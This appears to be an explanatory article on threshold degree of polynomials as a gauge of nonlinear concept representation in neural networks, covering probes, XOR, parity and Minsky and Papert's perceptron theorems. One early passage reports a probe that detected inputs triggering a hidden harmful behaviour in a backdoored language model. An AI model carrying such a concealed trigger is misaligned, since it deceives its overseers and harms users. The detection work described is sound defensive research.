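# Polynomial degree as a measure of how nonlinearly a neural network represents a concept

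## Probes, concepts and the limits of asking "linear or not"

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, try to find out which properties of the input those numbers carry. Their most common tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold. It is usually used to decide only whether a weighted sum recovers the property. Polynomial degree instead gives each concept a number, the lowest degree of polynomial whose sign separates inputs that have the property from those that lack it. A concept that a linear probe recovers has degree one, and one that requires products of two numbers has degree two.

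### Activations, probes and scores

An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries for each word or piece of a word, so every activation is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A concept here is a yes-or-no property of the input, such as whether a text mentions food. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats such properties as functions of the text alone, so a concept exists whether or not any network represents it. The remaining questions are whether the points for texts that mention food lie apart from the other points, and what kind of surface would divide them.

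Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the standard procedure. The researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it and records the activation *h* at a chosen layer. For a yes-or-no concept the probe then computes a score

score = w · h + b

where *w* holds one weight per coordinate and *b* sets the threshold, and it answers yes when the score is positive. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns a lower probability to the correct label. This is a convex problem, so there are no local minima in which the fit can get stuck, and an unlucky training run is not a likely excuse for a poor result. The researcher then scores the probe on inputs held back from training. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network,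 since they take a measurement at each layer without altering the network.

Another version takes even less computation because it needs no training. It sets *w* to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues used this method in 2024. They computed a direction from pairs of short exchanges in which an assistant answers yes or no to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. With that direction, they could pick out the inputs that triggered a hidden harmful behaviour in a language model, even though the pairs contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

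That detector had an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) above 0.99. Accuracy, the share of inputs that a probe labels correctly, is more familiar but can mislead when a concept is rare. If 5% of texts mention food, a probe that always answers no is 95% accurate. AUC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half (Li, 2024, *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*). If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on where one sets the threshold.

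A probe measures the format of information more than its presence. No layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, yet Alain and Bengio found that linear probes generally improve with depth. In ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. To illustrate the difference, they compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. Training isn't always responsible for the improvement. On handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% to 2% inside a network with random weights.

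### Why linear probes became the default

Much of the confidence in linear probes rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave an influential early statement of it, with two properties. An activation decomposes into features that one can understand independently, and each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 have strengths *a*₁ and *a*₂ and directions *W*₁ and *W*₂, the activation is *a*₁*W*₁ + *a*₂*W*₂. The features may be very complicated functions of the input, since only the step from feature strengths to activation has to be linear.

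There is a mechanical reason to expect this. A typical layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A neuron in the next layer can therefore pick up a linearly represented feature in one step, which it could not do, Elhage and colleagues argue, if the feature were stored nonlinearly. A linear probe performs nearly the same operation as that neuron, so its success at least shows that the concept is in a form the next layer could use. (Whether the next layer does use it is a separate matter, which calls for experiments that alter the activation.)

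Linear probes also take little compute, and they can compute little on their own. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, say linear probes are popular because they are hard to mistake for a large network that solves the task by itself. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives the same justification, that a nonlinear probe might work out the answer independently, in which case its accuracy would be poor evidence about the representation.

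Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, on which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak one, on which this holds for some concepts. They regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation, with good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates recovers each feature. The first does not guarantee the second. If at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*), whereas a linear decoder needs a number that grows almost as *k*². A layer between those two sizes could represent every feature linearly, yet some linear probes would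 still fail.

Features that occupy more than one dimension further complicate the question. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. They call this linear in one sense, because the circle lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear in another, because one direction is not enough to describe it. With the days stored this way, some concepts are linear for a probe and others are not. If the probe has only an idealised circle of seven evenly spaced points to use, a straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but no line can separate Monday and Thursday from the other five.

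### Four points that no line separates

The smallest example of this kind is XOR (exclusive or), which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. Suppose a layer has one direction for "mentions food" and another for "is a question", and let *x* and *y* be 1 when the corresponding property is present and 0 when it is absent. The concept "one of these but not both" is true at (0,1) and (1,0) and false at (0,0) and (1,1).

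No linear score *ax* + *by* + *c* can be positive at the two true points, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and negative at the two false ones, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The true points would require *b* + *c* > 0 and *a* + *c* > 0, which add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0. The false points would require *c* < 0 and *a* + *b* + *c* < 0, which add up to *a* + *b* + 2*c* < 0, a contradiction. *Chapter 8* of a university course on neural networks pairs a similar argument with a picture. The true points sit at opposite corners of a square, as do the false points, and the two diagonals cross at (0.5, 0.5). That crossing point would have to lie on both sides of any line that separated the two classes.

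No line can classify all four points correctly, but the rule "yes if *x* + *y* exceeds 0.5" is right everywhere except at (1,1), so the best a line can do is three out of four.

If the four cases are equally common, that makes 75% accuracy, but this comes entirely from the choice of threshold and isn't a partial success. The AUC is exactly 0.5 for every linear score. As the sums above show, the two true points always have the same total score as the two false points, so one pair lies inside the range of the other or coincides with it. If the true pair is on the outside, its higher member scores above both false points and its lower member scores below both. If it is on the inside, each true point scores above one false point and below the other. Either way, the true point scores higher in half the comparisons.

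Multiplying the two bits solves this. If *x* and *y* are the bits, each written as +1 when on and −1 when off, then *xy* is −1 when they differ and +1 when they agree, so XOR is true exactly when *xy* is negative.

| Food | Question | XOR | Best line: is the count of "on" bits above 0.5? | Product *xy* with bits as ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | no | no | +1 |
| off | on | yes | yes | −1 |
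| on | off | yes | yes | −1 |
| on | on | no | yes (wrong) | +1 |

With bits written as 0 and 1, the equivalent formula is *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which equals 1 when XOR is true and 0 when it is false. The two linear terms cancel when the bits are written as −1 and 1, but the highest product has two factors in both versions.

### Comparing a linear probe with a small network

When researchers suspect that a linear probe is missing something, they usually train a small neural network on the same activations and compare its score with the linear probe's. This network, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe, has a layer of hidden units between the activation and the answer. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. *Chapter 8* shows that two hidden units are enough for XOR. One switches on when *x* + *y* is at least 0.5, the other switches on when *x* + *y* is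 at most 1.5, and the output is yes when both are on.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) is typical of the practice. It compares a linear probe for the truth of medical answers with an MLP of 128 hidden units at the same layer, on the reasoning that a substantially higher AUC for the MLP would mean that no single direction captures the whole signal. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a "probe gap", MLP accuracy minus linear accuracy, and treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. However, this gap measures information that is present but not aligned with the network's output, so a concept with a clean direction of its own could also produce a gap if the output layer did not use that direction.

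Linear and MLP probes often perform almost equally well. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) probed six models for the language of a text and found an average difference of less than one percentage point. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe at 19 layers across four audio-language models, and the MLP's advantage ranged from −4.1 to +0.4 points, with a mean of −1.0. The paper concludes that its linear probes decoded nearly as much as any probe could. This is probably roughly right, but an MLP with 256 hidden units can imitate a linear probe almost perfectly, so one that does four points worse has been poorly fitted and could miss a nonlinear signal too.

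When a nonlinear probe does outperform a linear one, it can be hard to tell where the extra accuracy comes from. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. In an early layer, the MLP probe scored 0.214 on the paper's measure of spatial information, well above the linear probe. But the same MLP scored 0.218 when its only input was a list of the words in the text. By layer 10, the MLP's advantage had disappeared. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* also reports higher accuracy from nonlinear probes, but sets the difference aside because accuracy rose and fell across the layers in the same way with both types of probe. That was reasonable for a paper about trends across layers, but it leaves the extra accuracy unexplained.

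Even a large, well-controlled gap carries very little detail. Consider three concepts:

- XOR of two bits.
- Parity of six bits, which is true when an odd number of them are on.
- Whether a point in the plane lies inside a circle, when the points are scattered evenly in all directions around its centre.

With the bits written as ±1, reversing the sign of every coordinate doesn't change the label for the circle, XOR or six-bit parity. Every linear score therefore has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on all three (assuming that all combinations of bits are equally common), while a wide enough MLP with enough training data can get close to 1. The probe gap is then the same for all three and about as large as it can be, although the concepts have little in common. The circle needs only the squares of the two coordinates and XOR needs one product of two, but six-bit parity requires a product of all six bits,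 as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969. The gap doesn't distinguish parity from the two simpler concepts, or the circle from XOR, whose positive examples sit in opposite corners. The size of the MLP doesn't help either, because the experimenter picks it beforehand (128, 256 and 512 hidden units in the papers above) and often tries only one.

Polynomial degree provides the missing scale, with linear probes at degree one. Lee and Kondor consider families of probes with continuous scores that meet two conditions: the scores form a finite-dimensional linear space, and the family stays the same when one rotates, stretches or shifts the coordinates of activation space. They prove that the only such families are the polynomials up to some fixed degree and the trivial family that always outputs zero.

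We can grade how nonlinearly a layer represents a concept by the lowest degree of polynomial whose sign separates the activations that carry the concept from those that do not. Among the three toy concepts, this degree is two for XOR, six for parity and two for the circle. XOR and the circle have the same degree, so degree alone does not determine the shape. The coefficients of the fitted polynomial distinguish the two, with the weight on *xy* for XOR and on *x*² + *y*² for the circle.

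## Perceptron order: the lowest degree that gets the sign right

Minsky and Papert introduced this way of grading properties in the 1960s, under the name "order", to work out what a perceptron could recognise. A perceptron is a machine that decides whether a picture fits a pattern by adding up weighted evidence from many small tests. Its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, and his colleagues had shown that it would learn any pattern for which suitable weights existed, but almost nobody had asked which patterns those were.

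Their pictures were grids of *n* squares, each black or white, so a property of a picture is a yes-or-no function of *n* bits. The bits could also represent concepts that a layer stores along separate directions, like "mentions food" and "is a question" in the XOR example. Activations are real numbers and need a slightly different definition, but the theory is simplest for bits.

### Weighted votes from small tests

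Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, started from tests that each depend on only some of the inputs. A test φ outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it can be any function of the inputs it looks at. A set of tests is enough to recognise a property if there are weights α and a threshold θ such that the property is true exactly when

α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + … > θ

The order of the property is the smallest *k* for which this works when each test depends on at most *k* inputs. The number of tests and the size of the weights don't count towards the order, so a property of order two may still require thousands of tests.

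Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, the book that grew out of this work, give the example of a seesaw. Pebbles lie at some of seven equally spaced positions, with the pivot under the fourth. If *x*ᵢ is 1 when there is a pebble at position *i* and 0 when there is none, the seesaw tips to the right exactly when

−3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − *x*₃ + *x*₅ + 2*x*₆ + 3*x*₇ > 0

Each test looks at a single position, so this property has order one. A linear probe on the bits could read only properties of order one and the two constant properties, "always yes" and "always no", which need no inputs and have order zero.

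The book also considers tests that can look at any number of squares as long as the squares are close together, but Minsky and Papert found that restriction less interesting. Order depends only on how many inputs a test combines, regardless of where they are, so it suits activations, whose coordinates have no spatial arrangement.

### Why order is the same as threshold degree

Products of bits can replace the tests. Take a test that looks at three inputs and answers yes only when the first is on and the other two are off. In arithmetic, this is

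*x*₁(1 − *x*₂)(1 − *x*₃) = *x*₁ − *x*₁*x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃

A test that accepts several patterns is the sum of one such product for each pattern, because an input can match only one pattern. So any test of *k* inputs, and any weighted sum of such tests, is a polynomial of degree at most *k*. Conversely, the monomial *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is a test of three inputs, since it equals 1 when all three are on and 0 otherwise. A property therefore has a formula with tests of at most *k* inputs exactly when it has one with monomials of degree at most *k*.

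If we move the threshold to the left-hand side, the order is the lowest degree of a real polynomial that is positive wherever the property is true and negative wherever it is false. Computer scientists now call this the threshold degree. It is also known as strong degree, voting polynomial degree, PTF degree and sign degree (Sherstov and Wu, 2019, *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on the Threshold Degree and Sign-Rank of AC0*).

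If the polynomial is zero on some input, a small change to its constant term makes it nonzero there without changing any of its other signs, because there are only finitely many inputs. Powers such as *x*₁² are unnecessary because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. Every monomial therefore reduces to a product of different bits, so no property of *n* bits has a degree above *n*. Writing the bits as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 replaces each *x* with (*y* + 1)/2, which leaves the degree unchanged.

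Requiring the polynomial to get only the sign right can greatly reduce the degree it needs. The OR of *n* bits is true when at least one of them is on. If no bit is raised to a power above one, the only polynomial that equals 1 when OR is true and 0 when it is false is 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)…(1 − *x*ₙ), which has degree *n*. But *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ − ½ has the right sign on every input, so the threshold degree of OR is one.

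### Properties of degree one, two and three

AND, like OR, has perceptron order one, because all *n* bits are on exactly when their sum exceeds *n* − ½. XOR has order two, because *x* + *y* − 2*xy* − ½ has the right sign on all four inputs and no linear score does.

"Exactly *M* of the bits are on" looks as though it should get harder as the number of bits grows, but it has degree two for any number of bits (or one, if *M* is zero or all of them). Minsky and Papert's formula for it is

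(2*M* − 1) × (sum of all bits) − 2 × (sum of *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ over all pairs) ≥ *M*²

where each pair counts once. To check it, let *N* be the number of bits that are on. The sum of the bits is then *N*, and the sum over pairs is *N*(*N* − 1)/2, because a product is 1 only when both of its bits are on. The left-hand side simplifies to 2*MN* − *N*². Subtracting *M*² from both sides leaves −(*N* − *M*)² ≥ 0, which is true only when *N* = *M*. For *M* = 2, the left-hand side takes the values 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 as *N* goes from 0 to 4, and it reaches the threshold of 4 only at *N* = 2.

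The degree stays low for some geometric properties too. A figure fails to be convex when it contains two points *p* and *r* but leaves out some point *q* on the line segment between them. The test for one such triple is

*x*ₚ*x*ᵣ(1 − *x*_q) = *x*ₚ*x*ᵣ − *x*ₚ*x*_q*x*ᵣ

and the figure is convex exactly when the sum of these tests over all triples is less than 1. Convexity therefore has order at most three, however fine the grid. (Minsky and Papert presumed that order two would not be enough, but they did not prove it.) Intuition is an unreliable guide here. One might expect a test for hollow squares to need at least four points at a time in order to compare the lengths of the sides, but Minsky and Papert report that three are enough.

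### Why parity needs every bit

Minsky and Papert proved that the parity of *n* bits has order *n*, the highest possible, so at least one test must depend on every bit. Their method turns a polynomial in many variables into a polynomial in one variable.

Suppose *p* is a polynomial of degree *k* that is positive when the number *N* of "on" bits is odd and negative when it is even. Shuffling the bits doesn't change *N*, so *p* has the same sign for every ordering of the bits. The average of *p* over all orderings has that sign too, so it also computes parity, and its degree is at most *k*. The averaged polynomial is much simpler, because all monomials with the same number of factors have the same coefficient. With three bits, for example, 5*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2*x*₃ averages to 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃).

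The next step is to add up all the monomials with *j* factors. Each one equals 1 if its *j* bits are all on and 0 otherwise, so their sum is the number of ways to choose *j* bits from the *N* that are on. This number is *N*(*N* − 1)…(*N* − *j* + 1)/*j*!, a polynomial of degree *j* in *N*. The averaged polynomial therefore depends on the input only through *N*, and we can write it as

*q*(*N*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*N* + *a*₂*N*(*N* − 1)/2 + …

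with degree at most *k*.

Since *q* computes parity, it is negative at *N* = 0, positive at 1, negative at 2, and so on up to *N* = *n*. It therefore changes sign *n* times, crossing zero each time. A polynomial of degree *k* has at most *k* zeros, so *k* is at least *n*. Degree *n* is also enough, as it is for every property of *n* bits.

Minsky and Papert also proved that when bits are written as 0 and 1, the polynomial must contain every possible product of bits, which makes 63 products for six bits. For any set of bits, setting all the others to 0 leaves only the terms made from that set. Those terms must compute the set's parity, which the theorem shows is impossible without the product of all its bits. The coefficients also grow very large. When bits are written as −1 and +1, parity needs only the product of all the bits, just as XOR needs only *xy*.

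Most of this argument has nothing to do with parity in particular. It works for any property that depends only on how many bits are on, and the threshold degree of such a property equals the number of times the answer changes as *N* rises from 0 to *n*. The averaging argument shows that a lower degree is impossible. To reach this degree, one builds a polynomial in *N* that crosses zero between each pair of neighbouring counts with different answers. Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, credit this general form to a 1994 paper by Aspnes and colleagues. For six bits it gives:

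| Property of six bits | Answer for *N* = 0, 1, …, 6 (1 = yes) | Threshold degree |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is on (OR) | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| More than half are on | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Exactly two are on | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 2 |
| The number on is a multiple of three | 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 | 4 |
| An odd number are on (parity) | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 6 |

Viswanathan and colleagues also linked threshold degree to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer moves information between positions in a text with attention heads, each of which takes a weighted average over the positions. They considered a single layer of *H* heads that reads *n* bits, followed by a linear threshold on its output. Each head adds a ratio of two linear functions of the bits to the final score, and the denominator is always positive. Multiplying the score by all *H* denominators therefore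 keeps its sign and gives a polynomial of degree at most *H*, so the layer needs at least as many heads as the threshold degree of the property it computes. For properties that depend only on the number of "on" bits, the minimum number of heads equals the threshold degree, so *n*-bit parity takes exactly *n* heads. Other properties can need more heads than their degree. For example, one property of ten bits has degree two but needs at least three heads. The OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol derived the main theorems, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

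### The degree of an XOR

Suppose a polynomial *p* of degree *a* has the right sign for one property and a polynomial *q* of degree *b* has the right sign for another. The XOR of the two properties is true when *p* and *q* have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. So −*pq* has the right sign for the XOR, and the degree of the XOR is at most *a* + *b*. (This needs *p* and *q* to be nonzero on every input, which a small change to their constant terms ensures.)

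Parity reaches this limit, since it is the XOR of *n* single bits, each of degree one. The degree can also be much lower than the sum. For example, the XOR of any property with itself is always false, so it has degree zero. The rule also gives another proof that "exactly *M* bits are on" has degree at most two. Every input satisfies "at least *M*" or "at most *M*", both of degree one, and it satisfies both only when exactly *M* bits are on. The property is therefore the negation of their XOR, and negation doesn't change the degree because it only flips the sign of the polynomial.

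No such rule holds for AND and OR. Minsky and Papert claimed that the AND of two properties of order one can have an arbitrarily high order, and *The AND/OR theorem for perceptrons* proves a more general form of this claim.

### One in every box, and connectedness

Parity is a slightly artificial example, but Minsky and Papert's other main theorem concerns a property that comes up more easily in practice. If the inputs are divided into *m* separate boxes of 4*m*² inputs each, the one-in-a-box property holds when every box contains at least one input that is on. This property has order at least *m*. For example, if a document had to cover ten topics and 400 phrases could introduce each one, "the document covers every topic" would have order at least ten in the 4,000 bits that record which phrases occur.

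The proof again starts with an average, but this time it only shuffles bits within their own box. The result is a polynomial *Q* of degree at most *k* in the counts *N*₁, …, *N*ₘ, where *N*ᵢ is the number of "on" bits in box *i*. It must be positive when all the counts are at least 1 and negative when any of them is 0. The trick is to let all the counts depend on a single number *t*, through

*N*ᵢ = (*t* − (2*i* − 1))²

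With two boxes, the counts for *t* = 0 to 4 are:

| *t* | *N*₁ = (*t* − 1)² | *N*₂ = (*t* − 3)² | Does every box have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | no |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | yes |

Each odd value of *t* empties one box and each even value leaves something in both, so the answer changes four times. In general, it changes 2*m* times as *t* goes from 0 to 2*m*, and each box needs 4*m*² inputs to hold the squares. Because each count is quadratic in *t*, *Q* becomes a polynomial of degree at most 2*k* in *t*. It needs at least 2*m* zeros, so *k* is at least *m*.

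There are *n* = 4*m*³ inputs, so the bound is the cube root of *n*/4. The true degree can't be much higher, because a later result by Klivans and Servedio, described by Sherstov and Wu, implies that properties of this kind have degree at most about *n*^(1/3) log *n*. Adding more layers of ANDs and ORs can raise the degree much more. For any ε > 0, Sherstov and Wu constructed a circuit with a fixed number of layers whose threshold degree grows at least as fast as *n*^(1 − ε).

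The result for connectedness follows from the one-in-a-box theorem. A figure is connected if any black square can be reached from any other by moving between black squares that share an edge. Take a grid with 2*m* + 1 rows of 4*m*² squares, colour the odd-numbered rows entirely black, and leave the even-numbered rows free. Each black square in an even row joins the black rows above and below it, so the figure is connected exactly when every even row contains at least one black square. This is the one-in-a-box property with the even rows as boxes.

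Suppose a polynomial of degree *k* recognises connectedness on this grid. Setting the variables for the odd rows to 1 gives a polynomial of degree at most *k* for the one-in-a-box property, so *k* is at least *m*. No fixed order is therefore enough for grids of every size. Minsky and Papert soon improved the growth rate, and Wang (2000) states their stronger result that the order of connectedness grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of squares. The order is finite on any one grid, but Minsky and Papert calculated that on a 100 × 100 grid whose opposite edges join up, a perceptron for connectedness needs tests that each cover many hundreds of squares.

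Convexity has order at most three, while the order of connectedness has no upper limit. By Euler's relation between corners, edges and faces, which Minsky and Papert also used, the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes equals the number of black squares, minus the number of adjacent black pairs, plus the number of solid 2 × 2 blocks. (White squares that touch only at a corner count as joined here.) So "the figure has more pieces than holes" has order at most four on a grid of any size.

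### Most properties have a degree near *n*/2

People chose all the properties above for a reason, so to judge whether a low degree is remarkable, we also need to know the degree of a random property. We can create one by flipping a coin to decide the answer for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs of *n* bits. Anthony (2026) proved in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* that such a property almost always has threshold degree *n*/2 if *n* is even, and (*n* − 1)/2 or (*n* + 1)/2 if *n* is odd. For large *n*, the probability of an exception is at most exp(−*c* · 2^(*n*/2)/*n*), where *c* is a positive constant.

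The theorem settles a conjecture that Aspnes, Beigel, Furst and Rudich made in 1991. Wang and Williams made a similar conjecture that year, and *Jackson's inequality on the hypercube* (2024) still described it as open. Anthony proved Wang and Williams's conjecture in full for even *n*. For odd *n*, they also predicted that the two middle degrees would become equally common, which nobody has proved yet.

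We can see by counting why few properties have low degree. A polynomial of degree at most *d* has one coefficient for each product of at most *d* bits. If there are *m* coefficients, each polynomial is a point in *m*-dimensional space. For each input, the polynomials that equal zero on that input form a flat surface through the origin, and a polynomial's sign on that input depends on which side of the surface it lies. The 2ⁿ surfaces cut the space into regions, one for each property of degree at most *d*. A classical bound on the number of regions implies that the share of all properties with degree at most *d* is no larger than the probability of getting fewer than *m* heads in 2ⁿ − 1 fair coin flips.

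About half of the flips should come up heads, so this probability is tiny unless *m* is close to half of 2ⁿ. That happens when *d* is close to *n*/2, because about half of all products of *n* bits have *n*/2 factors or fewer. With ten bits, polynomials of degree at most four have 386 coefficients. The expected number of heads in 1,023 flips is about 512, and fewer than 386 would be almost eight standard deviations below that. So fewer than one in a hundred trillion properties of ten bits have degree four or less.

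Anthony published this half of the argument in 1995, and Alon found it independently. Proving that degrees above the middle are also rare took much longer. Earlier researchers lowered the upper limit for almost all properties from 19*n*/20 to 0.89*n*, and then to *n*/2 plus a term of order √(*n* ln *n*). Anthony removed the extra term by turning the question into one about Reed–Muller error-correcting codes, in which each codeword lists the values of a polynomial in arithmetic modulo 2. If each entry is erased with probability ½, the probability that a random property has a degree above *d* is at most twice the probability that the remaining entries fail to determine the codeword. The proof then shows that this failure is very unlikely once *d* reaches the middle.

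Although both are rare, degrees above the middle are much more common than degrees below it. To have a high degree, a property only has to coincide with parity on a small part of its inputs. If it does so whenever certain bits are off, say, and more than half of the bits remain free, its degree is already above *n*/2, since fixing some of the bits can't raise the degree. The answers on all the other inputs can be anything. A low degree, by contrast, constrains the answers on every input at once. (Anthony (2026), in *Logarithmic asymptotics for polynomial threshold functions*, estimates how many properties there are up to each degree.)

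A low degree is therefore informative, because it is very unlikely to arise by chance. A property of 20 bits is a table of 1,048,576 answers, and if those answers are random, its degree is almost certainly at least ten. If the degree is two, the sign of a polynomial with 211 coefficients reproduces the entire table, using only weights on single bits and pairs of bits plus a constant.

A low degree is less surprising for the concepts researchers study than for random ones. OR, majority and "exactly *M*" have degree one or two for any number of bits, and many useful concepts are probably more like these than like a random table. The number of labelled inputs also matters. The counting argument works for any set of inputs, but it guarantees that a polynomial will usually fail to fit random answers only when there are well over twice as many inputs as coefficients. A perfect fit with 211 coefficients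 would be weak evidence that the labels aren't random if there were 300 examples, and very strong evidence if there were 3,000.

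## Concepts of high degree that a small network computes easily

A high degree is harder to interpret than a low one. Parity has the highest degree possible for a property of *n* bits, yet a network with a single hidden layer can compute it with *n* + 1 units. For some other properties, the degree grows without limit as *n* increases, but three units are always enough. Degree is a poor guide to how hard a concept is for a neural network to compute, even for some ordinary concepts.

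### Parity with one hidden layer

A threshold unit outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. To compute the parity of *n* bits, take *n* hidden units, where unit *h*ₖ outputs 1 when at least *k* bits are on. An output unit then adds up the hidden units with alternating signs. For three bits, the whole network is:

- *h*₁ = 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ > 0.5
- *h*₂ = 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ > 1.5
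- *h*₃ = 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ > 2.5
- answer yes if *h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃ > 0.5

| Bits on | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | *h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

This is a special case of a formula that Minsky and Papert gave for any property that depends only on the number *N* of "on" bits. If *f*(*N*) is the answer, written as 0 or 1, then

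*f*(*N*) = *f*(0) + [*f*(1) − *f*(0)]*h*₁ + [*f*(2) − *f*(1)]*h*₂ + … + [*f*(*n*) − *f*(*n* − 1)]*h*ₙ

The network needs a hidden unit only where the answer changes from one count to the next, so the number of hidden units equals the number of changes, which is also the threshold degree. For these properties, a higher degree therefore means a wider network, but the network grows far more slowly than the polynomial. For parity on ten bits written as 0 and 1, the standard polynomial has 1,023 products and coefficients as large as 512 in magnitude, while the network has 10 hidden units and 110 connections, each with a weight of 1 or −1.

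Minsky and Papert's 1967 paper notes that parity is handled neatly by machines of a kind A. Gamba had proposed, in which one layer of perceptrons feeds another. They did not expect the extra layer to help with connectedness, for which they thought the number of units would approach the number of simple closed curves on the grid. A machine that works step by step does much better, because it can test connectedness by tracing the boundaries of the figure, which takes about 27 bits of working memory on a 100 × 100 grid.

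The size of network needed to compute parity also depends on the type of unit and the number of layers. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) counts connections in networks of sigmoid units, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With weights of moderate size and one hidden layer, parity takes roughly *n*² connections. With two hidden layers, a number proportional to *n* is enough. The same is true of every property that depends only on how many bits are on. Threshold units can't match that with any fixed number of layers.

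### The AND of two majorities

The network for parity grows with the number of bits, but the AND/OR theorem gives a case where the network stays the same size. The property is that more than half the bits are on in each of two separate groups, A and B, of 2*m* bits each. The condition on each group has degree one, but no fixed degree is enough for the combined property at every *m*. A network needs only three units however large the groups are, with one hidden unit for each majority and an output unit that turns on when both hidden units are on.

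The XOR of the two majorities has degree at most two, whatever the size of the groups, because the degree of an XOR is no higher than the sum of the degrees of its parts. It is odd that AND causes trouble here when XOR doesn't, since XOR is the textbook example of a function a linear classifier can't compute.

The proof in *The AND/OR theorem for perceptrons* assumes that some degree *D* is enough for every *m* and derives a contradiction in three steps.

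1. Averaging over all orderings within each group, as in the one-in-a-box proof, gives a polynomial in *N*_A and *N*_B, the numbers of "on" bits in the two groups. Let *x* = *N*_A − *m* and *y* = *N*_B − *m*. The polynomial is then positive at whole-number points where *x* and *y* are both above zero, and negative at all other whole-number points between −*m* and *m*.
2. There is one such polynomial for each *m*, and they all have the same limited set of possible terms. If we scale each list of coefficients to length 1, some subsequence of the lists converges. The limit is a single nonzero polynomial *Q* that is never negative in the upper-right quadrant and never positive in the other three, on the whole infinite grid.
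3. Let *y*ᵈ be the highest power of *y* in *Q*, and let *q*(*x*) be the polynomial that multiplies it. Choose a positive *x* where *q*(*x*) isn't zero. As *y* runs from very negative to very positive, *Q* has to change sign, so *d* is odd. Now choose a negative *x* where *q*(*x*) isn't zero. Here *Q* must not change sign, so *d* is even.

The same argument works for OR with the roles of positive and negative *x* exchanged. (Minsky and Papert's own argument produced one pair of properties with a high-order AND and another with a high-order OR, but did not guarantee that a single pair could do both. The later proof repairs this.)

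### From log *n* to *n*

The proof doesn't show how fast the degree grows, and for decades nobody had a good estimate. In *New degree bounds for polynomial threshold functions*, O'Donnell and Servedio showed that the degree for two majorities of *n* bits each is at least proportional to log *n* / log log *n*. Beigel, Reingold and Spielman had already found a polynomial whose degree is proportional to log *n*.

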